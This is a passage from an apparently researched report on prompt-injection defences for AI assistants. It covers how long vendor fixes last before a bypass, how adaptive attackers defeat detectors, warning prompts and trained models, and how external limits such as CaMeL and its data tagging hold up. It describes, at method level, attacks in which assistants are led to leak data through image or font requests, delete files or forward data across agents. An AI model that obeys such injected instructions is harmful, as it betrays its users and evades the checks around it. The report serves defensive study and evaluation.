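Medical researchers have the same problem in trials where some patients are still alive when the study ends. Their usual solution, the Kaplan–Meier method, uses each patient for as long as the researchers could observe them. Here, each day on which a bypass became public gives a fraction: the number of fixes that survived that day, divided by the number still under observation just before it. A standing fix leaves the count when its observation ends. Taking Comet's first file block as 21 days, the share that survived past day 156 is

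15/16 × 14/15 × 12/13 × 11/12 × 6/7 × 5/6 ≈ 0.53.

An estimated 53 percent of fixes last beyond 156 days, so the median must be longer than that. This is at least six times the 24-day median for failed fixes alone. We can't tell how much longer than 156 days the median is, because only five fixes have longer records and four of those have not failed yet.

Counting the three doubtful fixes as failures raises the median of the completed intervals from 24 days to about 130, because these fixes would have failed late, but it lowers the Kaplan–Meier median to a little over five months. Five months or more is therefore a better estimate than three or four weeks, but it is based on sixteen fixes from three companies, nine of them from Microsoft.

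### Fixes that were incomplete from the start

An interval of 24 days between a fix and a bypass usually measures how long it took someone to try a variant that the fix never covered. That variant would have worked on the first day.

How long a fix appears to last depends partly on when someone tests it, as Copilot for Word shows. iTnews' *Microsoft can't kill dogged researcher's Copilot for Word worm* reports that Håkon Måløy's demonstration quietly halved the financial figures in a report. The timeline on En Klype Salt shows that he found his bypass on 9 April, the day he confirmed the fix. Nothing is known to have changed in Copilot between 3 and 9 April, so if he had tested on 3 April, the interval between fix and bypass would probably have been zero. It might have been a month if he had tested later.

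Perplexity released its first block on local files on Friday 23 January and asked Zenity to check it. Zenity Labs reported a bypass the following Tuesday. Those four days, which included a weekend, measure how long a tester took to reply. ChatGPT's ban on changing addresses had a weakness that Schwartzman had described in 2024, more than a year before the ban existed, so the weakness was already public when the interval between that fix and its bypass began.

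In all seven completed cases, the bypass came from the person or team that had reported the original attack. They already had a working method, test accounts and a reason to check the vendor's work. A fix may therefore last a long time mainly because the original researchers moved on to another product.

Some fixes do decay, meaning they cover everything at first but a later change opens a gap. Salesforce's expired domain is one example, and the abilities that Microsoft 365 Copilot gained after the EchoLeak fix may be another. Connectors also keep changing. Besides PromptArmor's figures, The Next Web's *Four teams just broke AI agents four ways in ten days* (2026) reports that vendors rewrote 1,127 tool descriptions in six weeks. These descriptions affect when a model uses a tool, so rewriting them can change the model's behaviour while the fix stays the same.

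The difference matters most to vendors. They could catch a gap that exists from the start with more varied testing before release, and outside researchers have repeatedly found such gaps within a week. To catch decay, vendors need to repeat the tests whenever the model, the connectors or the list of permitted sites changes, even if nobody has reported a new attack.

### Which way the dates mislead

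The public record makes fixes look shorter-lived than they are, because researchers publish attacks that work and have little to write about when they fail to break a fix. Failed retests usually appear only as a remark in a story about something else. For example, Radware told SecurityWeek that its ShadowLeak attack no longer worked, while warning that a lot of exposure remained.

Researchers who were already waiting to test the fix found five of the seven bypasses within six days of it. Few fixes seem to be tested as closely in their sixth month. A cluster of early failures may therefore have more to do with when people test than with when fixes are weakest.

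Delays in publication, by contrast, make fixes look more durable than they are. Bypasses were published between zero and about 127 days after they were discovered. For Copilot for Word, the delay accounts for 110 of the 116 days that the fix appeared to last. OpenAI replaced the rule that ZombieAgent defeated about three weeks before Radware published the attack, so the rule's public durability of 156 days includes those three weeks. Bypasses that criminals keep to themselves have the same effect.

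Vendors also change products without saying so. Microsoft (2026) reports that several attacks on Copilot's memory could no longer be reproduced, but gives no dates that most outsiders could work from. Adversa AI's success rate against Gemini fell sharply between June and August, so there is no single day to start counting from. Unannounced changes can also distort the count for a fix that still holds. If Perplexity has rebuilt Comet's file handling since February, for example, the 297 days may cover two different protections.

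### Time to repair is a separate measure

A vendor can repair a flaw quickly but badly, as Perplexity first did after Brave's report, or take longer and repair it well. Assessing a repair therefore requires knowing how long users waited for it, as well as whether it worked and how long it lasted.

Fourteen of the sixteen fixes in the table have a known report date, and their median repair time was about three months. Repairs to ordinary software take about as long. The Zero Day Initiative, which passes researchers' findings to vendors, allows 120 days for a fix. *SoK* (2026) examined a sample of 1,417 advisories from the programme. For each year from 2016 to 2026, the median gap between report and release was 96 to 119 days. The sample covers only cases that ended in a fix.

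Those medians are just below the programme's deadline, which suggests that deadlines influence when vendors finish. The assistant cases fit this pattern. Perplexity released its first file block three days after Zenity's original 90-day deadline. Microsoft's second fix for Copilot for Word went live on 14 July, the day before Måløy was due to publish.

Some flaws are never fixed, so there is no fix whose lifespan can be measured. *Your Mailbox Is Mine* (2025) describes prompt injection flaws in email agents, which the researchers reported to 67 vendors. Only 22 acknowledged the problem, and none had repaired it when the paper appeared. If these vendors never release a fix, they won't appear in a table of failed fixes, although their users are worse off than Comet's were.

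### The same problem in ordinary software

Incomplete repairs are common outside AI assistants as well. *P2Patch* (2026) tested 101 software repairs that had already passed a check against the attack used to create them. Further attacks on the same flaw succeeded against 41 of them. Testing continued after the first success, alternating repairs with new attacks, and found 68 bypasses in total. Four of the repair runs had four bypasses each. A bypass counted only if the program misbehaved, but the researchers didn't automatically verify that each one differed in substance from the last, so some may be very similar.

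In *Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (October 2026), Heldt, Turk and colleagues set AI agents against each other in five software environments, four with flaws the team had investigated and one with a flawed protocol built for the study. In 117 of the rounds, the defending agent changed the program's source code and the attacking agent then responded. The attacker won 115 of these rounds.

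The attacker also won a round if the defender's repair didn't build or broke the program's normal functions, so the 98 percent figure isn't the share of working fixes that fell to a new attack. In two of the environments, which supplied 25 of the 117 rounds, AI agents had scored zero on repair in separate tests, so many of the attacker's wins there may reflect bad repairs. The researchers examined only five rounds closely enough to establish whether a patch had first worked and then failed, and they warn against treating every win as a bypass.

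The 117 rounds were also not independent. The agents continued in the same sessions, and each round began with the program as the previous one had left it, so one badly repaired program could produce a series of attacker wins. Both defender wins came from the environment with the most rounds, 49. The attacker could also read each patch, which nobody outside OpenAI or Microsoft can normally do when attacking an assistant.

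The study also reports a result closer to a bypass rate. Heldt and colleagues looked at periods in which the defender's code stayed the same and the original attack no longer worked. At least one other attack succeeded in 92 of 524 such periods, or about 18 percent. The percentage doesn't apply directly to released patches, because these periods include half-finished repairs and many come from the same sessions. But it supports the same practical point as *P2Patch*, that a failed replay of the reported attack is weak evidence of a complete repair.

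Real attackers exploited this weakness before AI assistants existed. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for unknown software flaws, studied zero-days, which are flaws that attackers use before the vendor has a patch. The team judged six of the 24 zero-days discovered in 2020 to be closely related to flaws already made public. At least nine of the 18 from the first half of 2022 were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of those nine were variants of zero-days from 2021, so attackers had returned within roughly a year.

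Project Zero's figures are better evidence of real danger than the table of assistant fixes, because criminals and spies used these flaws against actual targets. But the figures give the share of attacks that used variants of patched flaws, not the share of patches that failed. If vendors had patched 1,000 flaws and attackers had found usable variants of nine, half of the 18 attacks would have used variants even though more than 99 percent of the patches had held.

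## How do detectors, warning prompts and trained models hold up against attackers who adapt?

A restriction on links or sites blocks one way of doing harm, while detectors, warning prompts and training are meant to stop the model from acting on any injection, including one that nobody has reported yet. To show that such a defence works, developers usually run a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written without knowledge of the defence. They report the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's goal, and for many defences it is close to zero.

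An adaptive attacker studies how a defence responds and revises the attack until it works. Radware, Zenity and Håkon Måløy all did this against live products, so adaptive tests are a better guide than non-adaptive ones to how a defence would perform after release.

### How the three defences work

A detector is a classifier that scans outside content before the assistant's model receives it. Developers usually build one by training a small language model on ordinary text and known attacks. A more elaborate design, MELON, tests the assistant's behaviour instead of the content's wording. It runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant tries the same action again, the action probably came from the outside content, because the user's request is no longer there.

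A warning prompt adds words or markers to the model's input without changing the model. The simplest kind tells the model to ignore commands in outside content. Spotlighting marks the text so that the model can tell trusted content from the rest, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the outside text. Developers can add any of these in minutes, but, as with role tags, nothing forces the model to follow them.

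Developers train the model on tasks that contain injections, adjusting it until it completes the user's task and disregards the injection. A well-trained model would write an honest summary of the bread page even if no detector flagged the line about flour.

### Static and adaptive results

*Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on agents built from two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama3-8B. Half of the 100 test cases aimed to steal data and half to do direct harm, such as making an unwanted payment. With no defence, the original attacks worked 56 percent of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9 percent on the Llama agent, and most defences lowered those rates. Adaptive attacks found by automated search then succeeded more than 50 percent of the time against every defence tested on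 each agent.

The detectors did especially badly. One caught 61 percent of the original attacks but only 1 percent of the revised ones on the Vicuna agent and 10 percent on the Llama agent. The search had full access to the models and detectors, including their internal calculations, which an outsider attacking ChatGPT or Copilot doesn't have. The experiment shows that these defences can fail, but not how hard it would be for an outsider to defeat them.

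*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities, reports a larger test under more realistic conditions. The researchers attacked twelve defences, a few of which target jailbreaks. The attacks succeeded more than 90 percent of the time against most of the defences, although most of the developers had originally reported rates near zero. In the tests on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of assistant tasks with injected instructions, the automated search had no access to the model's internals but did receive the detectors' confidence scores. It submitted text, observed the result and tried again, up to 800 times.

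The table shows what each defence added for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks the assistant completed when nobody was attacking it.

| Defence | Success in static test | Success with automated search | Median queries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
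| Prompt sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| PromptGuard (detector) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (detector) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| Protect AI (detector) | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| PIGuard (detector) | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| MELON (second run) | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |

The warning prompts barely slowed a determined attacker, who needed 14 queries instead of 13. The detectors Protect AI and PIGuard did slow the attacker down, but with either one the assistant completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. Few companies would ship a product like that, so they would set the detector to flag less. Nasr and colleagues note that it's unclear how much resistance would then remain.

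Training against known attacks did little better. Meta-SecAlign is a version of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B trained to resist injections. The training cut the attack success rate on the static test from 35 to 5 percent. Automated search still succeeded in 96 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent for the original model, but it needed a median of 37 queries instead of 14.

The choice of model mattered more than most of the added defences. With no extra defence, automated search succeeded in 100 percent of cases against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 75 percent against GPT-5 Mini. Adding Spotlighting lowered the GPT-5 Mini figure to 47 percent, though the researchers expect a larger search budget to raise it again. Both models' static scores were very different from their adaptive ones. GPT-5 Mini scored zero on the static test, which would have suggested that it needed no defence.

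### What human testers added

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants beat every challenge, producing 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting, 178 on prompt sandwiching and 69 on MELON.

In 29 scenarios, the participants and the automated search attacked the same defence on the same model. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69 percent of them. This comparison favours the people, because up to 500 of them could attempt a scenario and the search had a single run. Three people tried every scenario. The best of them succeeded in 75 percent, and the other two did worse than the search. So the people's advantage came largely from having many attackers with different ideas, which a popular product also faces.

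Often only a small share of submissions succeeded. On one MELON challenge with Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.3 percent did. The success rate was sometimes higher with a defence than without one. On a PromptGuard challenge with the same model, it was 23.8 percent with the detector and 9.3 percent without it. The detector is unlikely to have helped the attackers, so the difference probably reflects who was trying and how often they resubmitted attacks that had already worked. Success per submission is therefore a poor way to compare defences when the testers are volunteers.

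### Why rewording defeats so many defences

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) repeated the comparison with seven defences, using the most successful static attack and the most successful adaptive attack on each. On the small model Qwen3-4B, the average success rate was 21.7 percent for static attacks and 41.8 percent for adaptive ones. On Llama-3.1-8B, the adaptive rate was 11.5 points higher than the static rate. The average difference across the two models was 15.8 points.

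Part of that rise may come from the choice of test cases rather than from adaptation. The static tests used 420 cases, but running every search on all of them would have cost too much, so the adaptive tests used 40 that the researchers had selected because they were vulnerable. A fixed attack might also have succeeded more often on those 40 than on the full set. Nasr and colleagues found much larger differences on AgentDojo, which are stronger evidence that static tests overstate resistance.

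According to He and colleagues, attackers can get past detectors, warning prompts and most training by rewording an injection, because these defenses all depend on whether outside text resembles one. Since an attacker can't change what the user asked for, the researchers trained two models to reason, before each step, about whether their next action served the user's task. None of six adaptive attacks then succeeded more than 10 percent of the time, and the average success rates were 2.9 percent on one model and 3.8 percent on the other.

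This approach helps less when the user asks the assistant to follow someone else's instructions, such as those in a manager's email, because an attacker's request among them also appears to serve the task.

### What an attacker learns from failed attempts

Newer commercial models do much better than the ones in these experiments, but testing them with a single attack attempt can make them look safer than they are. *Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) gave an attacking model up to 15 rounds against a defending model in each of 21 scenarios, about half of them involving indirect injection. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests. The defender started each round afresh, while the attacker kept a record of what it had tried.

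In the first round, the attackers never succeeded against Opus or GPT-5.4 and succeeded 1 percent of the time against Gemini. Within 15 rounds, they had succeeded in 7.9 percent of contests against Opus, 9.5 percent against GPT-5.4 and 16.8 percent against Gemini, and the rates were still rising when the contests ended. A one-round test can therefore miss most of the attacks that would succeed over more rounds. The scenarios tested only what the models wrote, with no real tools or actions, so the percentages don't translate directly into risk for a product.

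The attackers benefited from what they had learned, not only from having more tries. In three scenarios, attackers with a record of earlier rounds won 13 of 36 contests, while those without one won none of 36, although they had the same 15 attempts. Memory also helped the defender. In a separate set of contests, the attackers' success rate fell from 57 to 31 percent when the defending model could recall earlier rounds. An assistant that handles each email as a new conversation lacks this protection.

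Jain and colleagues also found some benefit from a warning prompt, but it varied widely by scenario. They added one paragraph instructing the defender to prefer its original task when later text contradicted it, and successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 contests to 70. In two scenarios that relied on false claims of authority, successes fell from 23 of 90 to none. In a scenario where the defender had to protect a password, they stayed at 18 of 45. A developer who tested the paragraph on only one of these scenarios could have concluded that it solved the problem or that it did nothing.

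The defenders also had different weaknesses. In a larger rerun of the password scenario, Opus gave the password away in 30 of 60 contests and Gemini in 3. In one of the false-authority scenarios, Gemini failed in 26 of 60 contests and Opus in none. A company that switched models based on average scores could trade one weakness for another.

Jain and colleagues saved the attacks from 62 successful contests and repeated them word for word. The attacks worked in 67 percent of trials against the same model but in only 12 percent against a different one. Changing the model will therefore stop most existing attacks even if the new model is no more resistant than the old one. If a reported attack fails after a vendor upgrades its model, the vendor has learned little about whether a new attack would work, as Microsoft's upgrade of Copilot for Word to GPT-5.5 suggests.

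### Fifty queries and nine hundred

Models can differ widely in how well they resist adaptive attacks. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (Leong, 2026), a study by an independent researcher, tested whether false instructions in an agent's memory could make it delete files. An automated search targeted GPT-4.1-mini, which had a warning prompt. Within 50 queries, and without access to the warning's wording, the search found an attack that worked every time. Another search made 900 queries against Claude Sonnet 5 and never succeeded.

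The two searches used different models to write the attacks, which may explain part of the difference. A failed search also doesn't rule out that another search would succeed. Still, a gap this large suggests that a warning prompt can't make up for a model's own weak resistance.

The successful attack on GPT-4.1-mini later stopped working, and Leong could not establish why. OpenAI might have changed the model, requests might have gone to different servers, or the mix of test conditions might explain it. The model still tried to delete the protected files in 41 percent of trials with a varied set of other injections, so it was still vulnerable.

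Changes like this make it hard to say when a trained defence began or stopped working. In one set of tests under the same conditions, GPT-4.1 followed the injected instruction in 16 of 74 trials on one version of OpenAI's servers and in 1 of 126 on another. Someone who retested an attack and reached the second version could easily have reported a fix. Leong corrected several of the paper's headline figures in October 2026 and has released no data with the revised version, so the exact rates are not sufficiently supported.

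### Training attacker and defender together

A model trained on a fixed set of attacks soon learns the set and can learn nothing more from it. To address this, two research teams trained an attacker alongside the defender in September 2026.

*CODEL* (Yang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains a defender in rounds. In each round, an automated search looks for injections that still succeed against the current defender, and the researchers then train the defender on those failures. They score it separately for resisting the injection and for making progress on the user's task, so it can't earn a good score by abandoning the task whenever something looks suspicious. The training makes many of the old attacks useless, so the search has to find others in the next round.

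Over ten rounds, the attacker's success rate fell from 29.4 to 3.2 percent. The researchers also trained each side while the other was kept fixed. The success rate of a fixed set of attacks dropped from 40.4 to 4.5 percent within three rounds, after which the defender had little left to learn. When the defender was fixed instead, the attacker's success rate rose from 27.3 to 66.2 percent.

On AgentDojo, training reduced the attack success rate against the small model Qwen2.5-7B from 36.4 to 4.2 percent, and the model completed more of its ordinary tasks than before. Two sets of adaptive attacks that were not used in training succeeded 8.1 and 12.4 percent of the time, compared with 18.9 and 17.5 percent against Meta-SecAlign. The resistance carried over to new attacks, though both sets used AgentDojo's tasks, which were already familiar to the defender.

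In *CoER*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) let the attacker plant several injections during one task and revise each based on the previous one. They also kept old versions of both the attacker and defender models as opponents, because a defender trained only against the latest attacker might forget how to resist earlier ones.

Joint training alone cut the success rate of adaptive attacks on Qwen3.5-9B from 41.3 to 25.8 percent. The researchers then used the trained attackers against two stronger models and kept 5,760 examples, most of which showed the stronger models completing tasks safely under attack. After the defender trained on these examples, the rate fell to 0.2 percent. Over the whole process, the share of tasks the defender completed safely rose from 39.6 to 76.2 percent.

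The researchers tested the 0.2 percent figure by trying to break the finished defender in several ways. They trained a new attacker specifically against it, and that attacker's success rate peaked at 0.59 percent. They also gave four earlier attackers two attempts each at every case. The share of cases in which at least one attempt succeeded rose from 0.25 percent after one attempt to 4.97 percent after all eight.

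The defense looked less effective on AgentLAB, an outside benchmark. With GPT-5.4 writing the attacks, their success rate fell from 37.4 percent for the original model to 15.8 percent after joint training and 14.1 percent after the final stage. The examples used in that final stage had seemed to eliminate nearly all remaining attacks in the team's own test, but they made little difference against an attacker from another model family. The trained attackers had started from the same base model as the defender, and the researchers acknowledge that a different kind of attacker might find weaknesses that theirs missed.

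### When more attacks teach less

A study in November 2026 tested whether training a model on a larger collection of attacks makes it a better defender. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports that researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, against Qwen3-4B on 560 practice tasks. PISmith found 7,132 working attacks and RL-Hammer found 4,282. The researchers trained one copy of the model on each collection, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

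The copy trained on more attacks did worse. The most successful of the new attacks beat it in 19 of 40 tasks and beat the other copy in 11 of 40. The researchers attribute this at least partly to repetition in the training attacks. Once a tool for generating attacks finds a trick that works, it tends to reword it, so the model learns thousands of versions of a few attacks.

A difference of eight tasks in 40 could be chance, although the same pattern appeared in three of the team's four setups. The comparison also doesn't prove that adding attacks to a given collection does harm, because the two tools may differ in more than the size of their collections. *AutoPI* (2026) cites a more direct test, in which adding many automatically generated attacks, clustered around two templates, raised the success rate of an unfamiliar family of attacks from 25.7 to 30.7 percent.

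These results are compatible with those of CoDeL and CoER, because both projects took steps to keep the attacks changing. The Waterloo team's remedy, a system called PIPETTE, is similar. It sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attacking tool an extra reward for using a technique it hasn't used before. According to Zorz, attackers who revised their injections over around 250 tries succeeded against this defense in at most 10 percent of the same 40 tasks, which the team had chosen because they were vulnerable. The defended Qwen3-4B completed slightly more ordinary tasks than the original.

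The companies behind the large assistants also consider variety in attacks important. *AutoPI* notes that Google DeepMind trains Gemini on a wide variety of attacks and rewards its automated attacker for finding different techniques rather than new wordings. OpenAI requires its own attacker to vary its style. A vendor's claim that its model has resisted thousands of attacks therefore means little unless the vendor also explains how different they were.

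### OpenAI's continuous hardening

In the largest effort of this kind that OpenAI has described, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, trained an attacking model against several defending models at once, using about as much computing power as OpenAI spends on the equivalent stage of training for its recent products. In each exercise, the attacker may change one piece of outside content, such as a search result or an email, and can test versions on the defender before submitting a final one. Software checks that the attack uses only what a real outsider could control. The attacker earns a reward if the defender follows the injected instructions, and the defender earns one for resisting them and finishing the user's task.

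In early experiments with a single defender, the attacker often settled on one narrow type of attack. When it faced several defenders with different strengths, it had to look for each one's weakness.

OpenAI has used earlier versions of GPT-Red to supply training material for every production model since GPT-5.2. It used GPT-Red itself for GPT-5.6, which it described in July 2026 as its most resistant model so far. The company hopes that each stronger defender will help train a stronger attacker, which will then improve the next defender.

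The results depend heavily on which attacks OpenAI used:

- In scenarios from a public competition held in 2025, GPT-Red's attacks succeeded less than 4 percent of the time against GPT-5.6, and the rate had fallen steadily with each model since GPT-5.3.
- The attacks that people had written for that competition never succeeded against GPT-5.6.
- On GPT-Red's strongest attacks and on types of task that OpenAI had kept out of training, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50 percent and 89 percent of attacks, depending on the set.

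The competition attacks are a static test because they were written for older models. The 4 percent figure comes from an adaptive attacker, but that attacker had helped to train GPT-5.6, so a different one might do better. Wallace and colleagues point out that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never tried. However, these tests left out the protections that surround the model in a real product, which makes the model look more vulnerable than ChatGPT would be. The researchers conclude that "robustness remains far from solved".

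In Gray Swan's test of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the closest comparison, attackers succeeded in 2.0 percent of cases within 15 attempts. The two companies' figures can't be used to rank their models, because OpenAI averaged over separate attempts with its own attacker, while Gray Swan counted cases in which any of 15 attempts worked. Both companies have since released newer models.

Continuous hardening helps users only when they move to a new model. GPT-Red found working attacks against every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Anyone still using one of those models has only the resistance it was released with, plus any protection the surrounding product adds.

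### Low rates and repeated attempts

A success rate of 1 or 2 percent sounds reassuring, but attackers can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The expression in brackets is the chance that one attempt fails. Raising it to the power *n* gives the chance that they all fail.

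| Success per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 46% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 14% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.5% | 10% | 63% |

Reducing the success rate of attacks from 1 to 0.1 percent per attempt is an improvement, because an attacker needs about ten times as many tries for the same chance of success. But an automated search can make 1,000 tries with little effort.

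The formula assumes that attempts are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't help predict the next, but they rarely are. Attackers who learn from their failures do better than the formula predicts, as Jain and colleagues' contests showed. Attackers who use different methods can also do better together. In the CoER tests, a success rate of 0.25 percent on the first attempt would imply 2.0 percent after eight independent attempts, but the four attackers together reached 4.97 percent.

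The formula can also be far too pessimistic. If every case in Gray Swan's test of Opus 5 was equally vulnerable, a rate of 2.0 percent after 15 attempts would mean about 0.13 percent per attempt, and within 500 attempts attackers would succeed in about half the cases. But if 2 percent of the cases had a weakness and the rest had none, the rate would never exceed 2 percent, however many attempts the attackers made. The published figure fits both explanations, and only a test with many more attempts could distinguish them.

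Nasr and colleagues' results contain some evidence of such a ceiling, but it was a limit of one attack method rather than of the defences. Their automated search usually made little progress after its first 100 to 200 queries, yet human testers succeeded in every scenario where the search had failed.

An attacker can also make most of these attempts beforehand, as Zenity did with Comet. Jain and colleagues' saved attacks worked two-thirds of the time against the same model, so an attack that has already been tested has a good chance of succeeding the first time a victim's assistant processes it.

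Attackers can also target many people once each. If an injected email has a 0.1 percent chance of succeeding against each of the 100,000 assistants that process it, it will succeed against 100 of them on average, even if the outcomes are not independent.

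## Do limits enforced outside the model last longer?

Limits enforced outside the model are designed to work even if an attacker has deceived the model. Ordinary code decides what the assistant can do, using facts such as where data came from or which folder a file is in. Rewording an injection doesn't get an attacker past this code, because its decisions don't depend on the wording. These limits should therefore outlast detectors, and the strictest ones have held up much better in laboratory tests. However, few have a long record in live products, and some of those that do have failed because the rule left something out.

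Johann Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, applies the principle to Microsoft 365 Copilot. Copilot has to process private files and strangers' emails to be useful, so he calls its channel to the outside world "the only part of this system that is realistically enforceable".

OpenAI's link check is also ordinary code, and no injection can make it open an unknown address. The strength of such a limit depends on how completely its rule covers the harm. Rehberger found, for example, that a browser policy restricted the sites from which Copilot's previews could load images, but the list of permitted sites was long and varied between Word, Excel and the other places where Copilot runs. Some entries seemed to contain the usernames of individual employees. In October 2025 he reported that the policy was even looser for fonts, which browsers also fetch from the web, so private data could leave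 in a request for a font. Microsoft completed a fix on 5 March 2026. Perplexity's second file block for Comet had less to cover, since it only had to keep one agent away from local files.

### How CaMeL works

The best-known attempt at a more complete rule is CaMeL, which researchers at Google DeepMind published in spring 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's proposal, made two years earlier, to split an assistant into two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, but never receives outside text. A quarantined model processes the outside text and has no tools. The privileged model can refer to the quarantined model's results by name, as in "show the user email summary 1", without receiving their contents.

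*CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains a gap that DeepMind researchers found in the design that splits an assistant into a privileged model and a quarantined model. The split protects the choice of actions but not the data those actions use. Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's email address is in some meeting notes. The quarantined model has to find the address, and an injection in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The privileged model then sends the document to the wrong person, even though it never received the injection.

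CaMeL therefore also tracks the data. Suppose a user asks an assistant to find a bakery's email address in their sister's latest message and order two rye loaves. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps:

1. The privileged model writes a short program in a restricted form of Python, before anything opens the sister's message. The program fetches the message, extracts an email address from it and sends the order there.
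2. CaMeL's interpreter, the software that runs the program, fetches the message and gives it to the quarantined model. That model may return only an email address.
3. The interpreter attaches tags, known as capabilities, to every piece of data. They record where the data came from and who may read it. The text of the order comes from the user, while the bakery's address inherits the tags of the message that contained it.
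4. Before sending anything, the interpreter applies a rule for the email tool, such as "send only to addresses the user already trusts". If the bakery is among the user's contacts, the order goes out. If not, the interpreter can refuse or ask the user.

Suppose the sister had forwarded a message containing an injection. An instruction to delete the inbox would have no effect, because the program has no step that deletes anything and the quarantined model can't add one. If the injection made the quarantined model return a different address, that address would still carry the message's tags, so the rule would stop the order or show the user the unfamiliar address.

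*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "control-flow integrity" for protecting the plan. Outside data may affect which branch of the program runs, but it can't add an action the program didn't already contain. Protecting the data inside those actions is separate and depends on someone having written suitable rules.

### What CaMeL stops and what it costs

Three teams have re-run CaMeL on AgentDojo. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AutoDojo*, tested it against the benchmark's fixed attacks and against attacks that an AI model revised over six rounds, using only each version's success rate as feedback. *SecureClaw* (2026) compared CaMeL with a new defence on the full benchmark. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, tested CaMeL on the banking tasks.

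| Test | Attacks that succeeded against CaMeL | Ordinary tasks completed with CaMeL | Tasks completed in the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues: three groups of tasks, five models | 0 to 1.8% | 26 to 53% | 63 to 90% with no defence |
| *SecureClaw*: full benchmark | 0 of 629 | 29 of 97 (30%) | 59 of 97 (61%) with SecureClaw |
| Garby and colleagues: banking tasks, two models | none | 37.5% on both models | 67 and 71% with CaMeL's rules switched off |

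Adapting the attacks made almost no difference against CaMeL. On the small model GPT-4o-mini, the revised attacks raised the success rate against the detector PIGuard from 0 to 28 percent, while the rate against CaMeL stayed at zero. All the successes that Ma and colleagues recorded against CaMeL came from travel tasks, and they may not all be real. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two successes in CaMeL's original evaluation was also a travel task, in which the assistant merely quoted a hotel review and the benchmark wrongly counted the quotation as a successful attack.

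The loss of completed tasks is large, and it has two causes. One is that the privileged model has to plan before it sees the data. For example, it must write a program to handle an email it hasn't read, and it can't change the plan if the email turns out to be different. Peters-Gill and colleagues measured this effect alone by running CaMeL with no rules on AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks. Completion fell by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by only 13.4 points with the two strongest models tested, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Better planners should reduce this loss further.

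The rules also cause some tasks to fail, and a better model can't complete a task that a rule forbids. In Garby and colleagues' test, switching the rules on roughly halved the number of completed tasks. The test used only 16 different banking tasks, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain, but it appeared with both models.

Some designs reduce task completion less. ROPE, which Ma and some of the same colleagues developed, accepts a sensitive detail such as a payee only if it can trace it to the user. In the main tests, ROPE lowered task completion by at most about 7 points. But it let through 4.4 percent of the revised attacks on GPT-4o-mini, while CaMeL let through none.

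### Where CaMeL's guarantee ends

Some tasks require the assistant to let an outsider decide what it does. If a user says "read this file and pay the bill as it instructs", the payee is supposed to come from the file, so checking where the payee came from can't show whether it is genuine. Garby and colleagues built an agent, Randori, that resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both successful attacks involved a payment of this kind. Randori lets a plan declare in advance that it will accept certain outside data. Without that permission the attack failed, but Randori would also fail to pay a genuine bill.

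CaMeL had a related problem when its rules were turned off. When asked to follow a file's instructions precisely, the privileged model wrote a program with a branch for every available tool. Whoever wrote the file could then choose which tool to use, so the fixed plan no longer restricted much.

CaMeL's tracking can also contain ordinary programming mistakes. Garby and colleagues found that data could lose its "untrusted" tag when a program inserted it into a longer piece of text, and that a program could reveal a secret by skipping a step, which CaMeL didn't record. A programmer can correct such mistakes, and Garby and colleagues also wrote an interpreter whose central security properties a computer has checked. Still, these gaps went unreported for months, even though CaMeL was designed to track data carefully.

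Another gap appears when agents pass work to each other, because one agent can treat untrusted text from another as trusted. Peters-Gill and colleagues set up three agents that each ran CaMeL correctly and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. An instruction planted in the applicant database survived the summarizing. The messaging agent received it in another agent's request, mistook it for its own user's instruction, and also sent the data to an outsider.

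The proposed repair, multi-CaMeL, sends outside data through a separate channel that the receiving agent's planner can't see. Across five models, a benchmark's attacks succeeded on average 12.9 percent of the time with no protection, 0.2 percent with CaMeL on each agent and 0 percent with multi-CaMeL. The repair lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted all of these attacks unprotected, so a fixed benchmark like this can no longer be used to measure how much CaMeL adds to a strong model.

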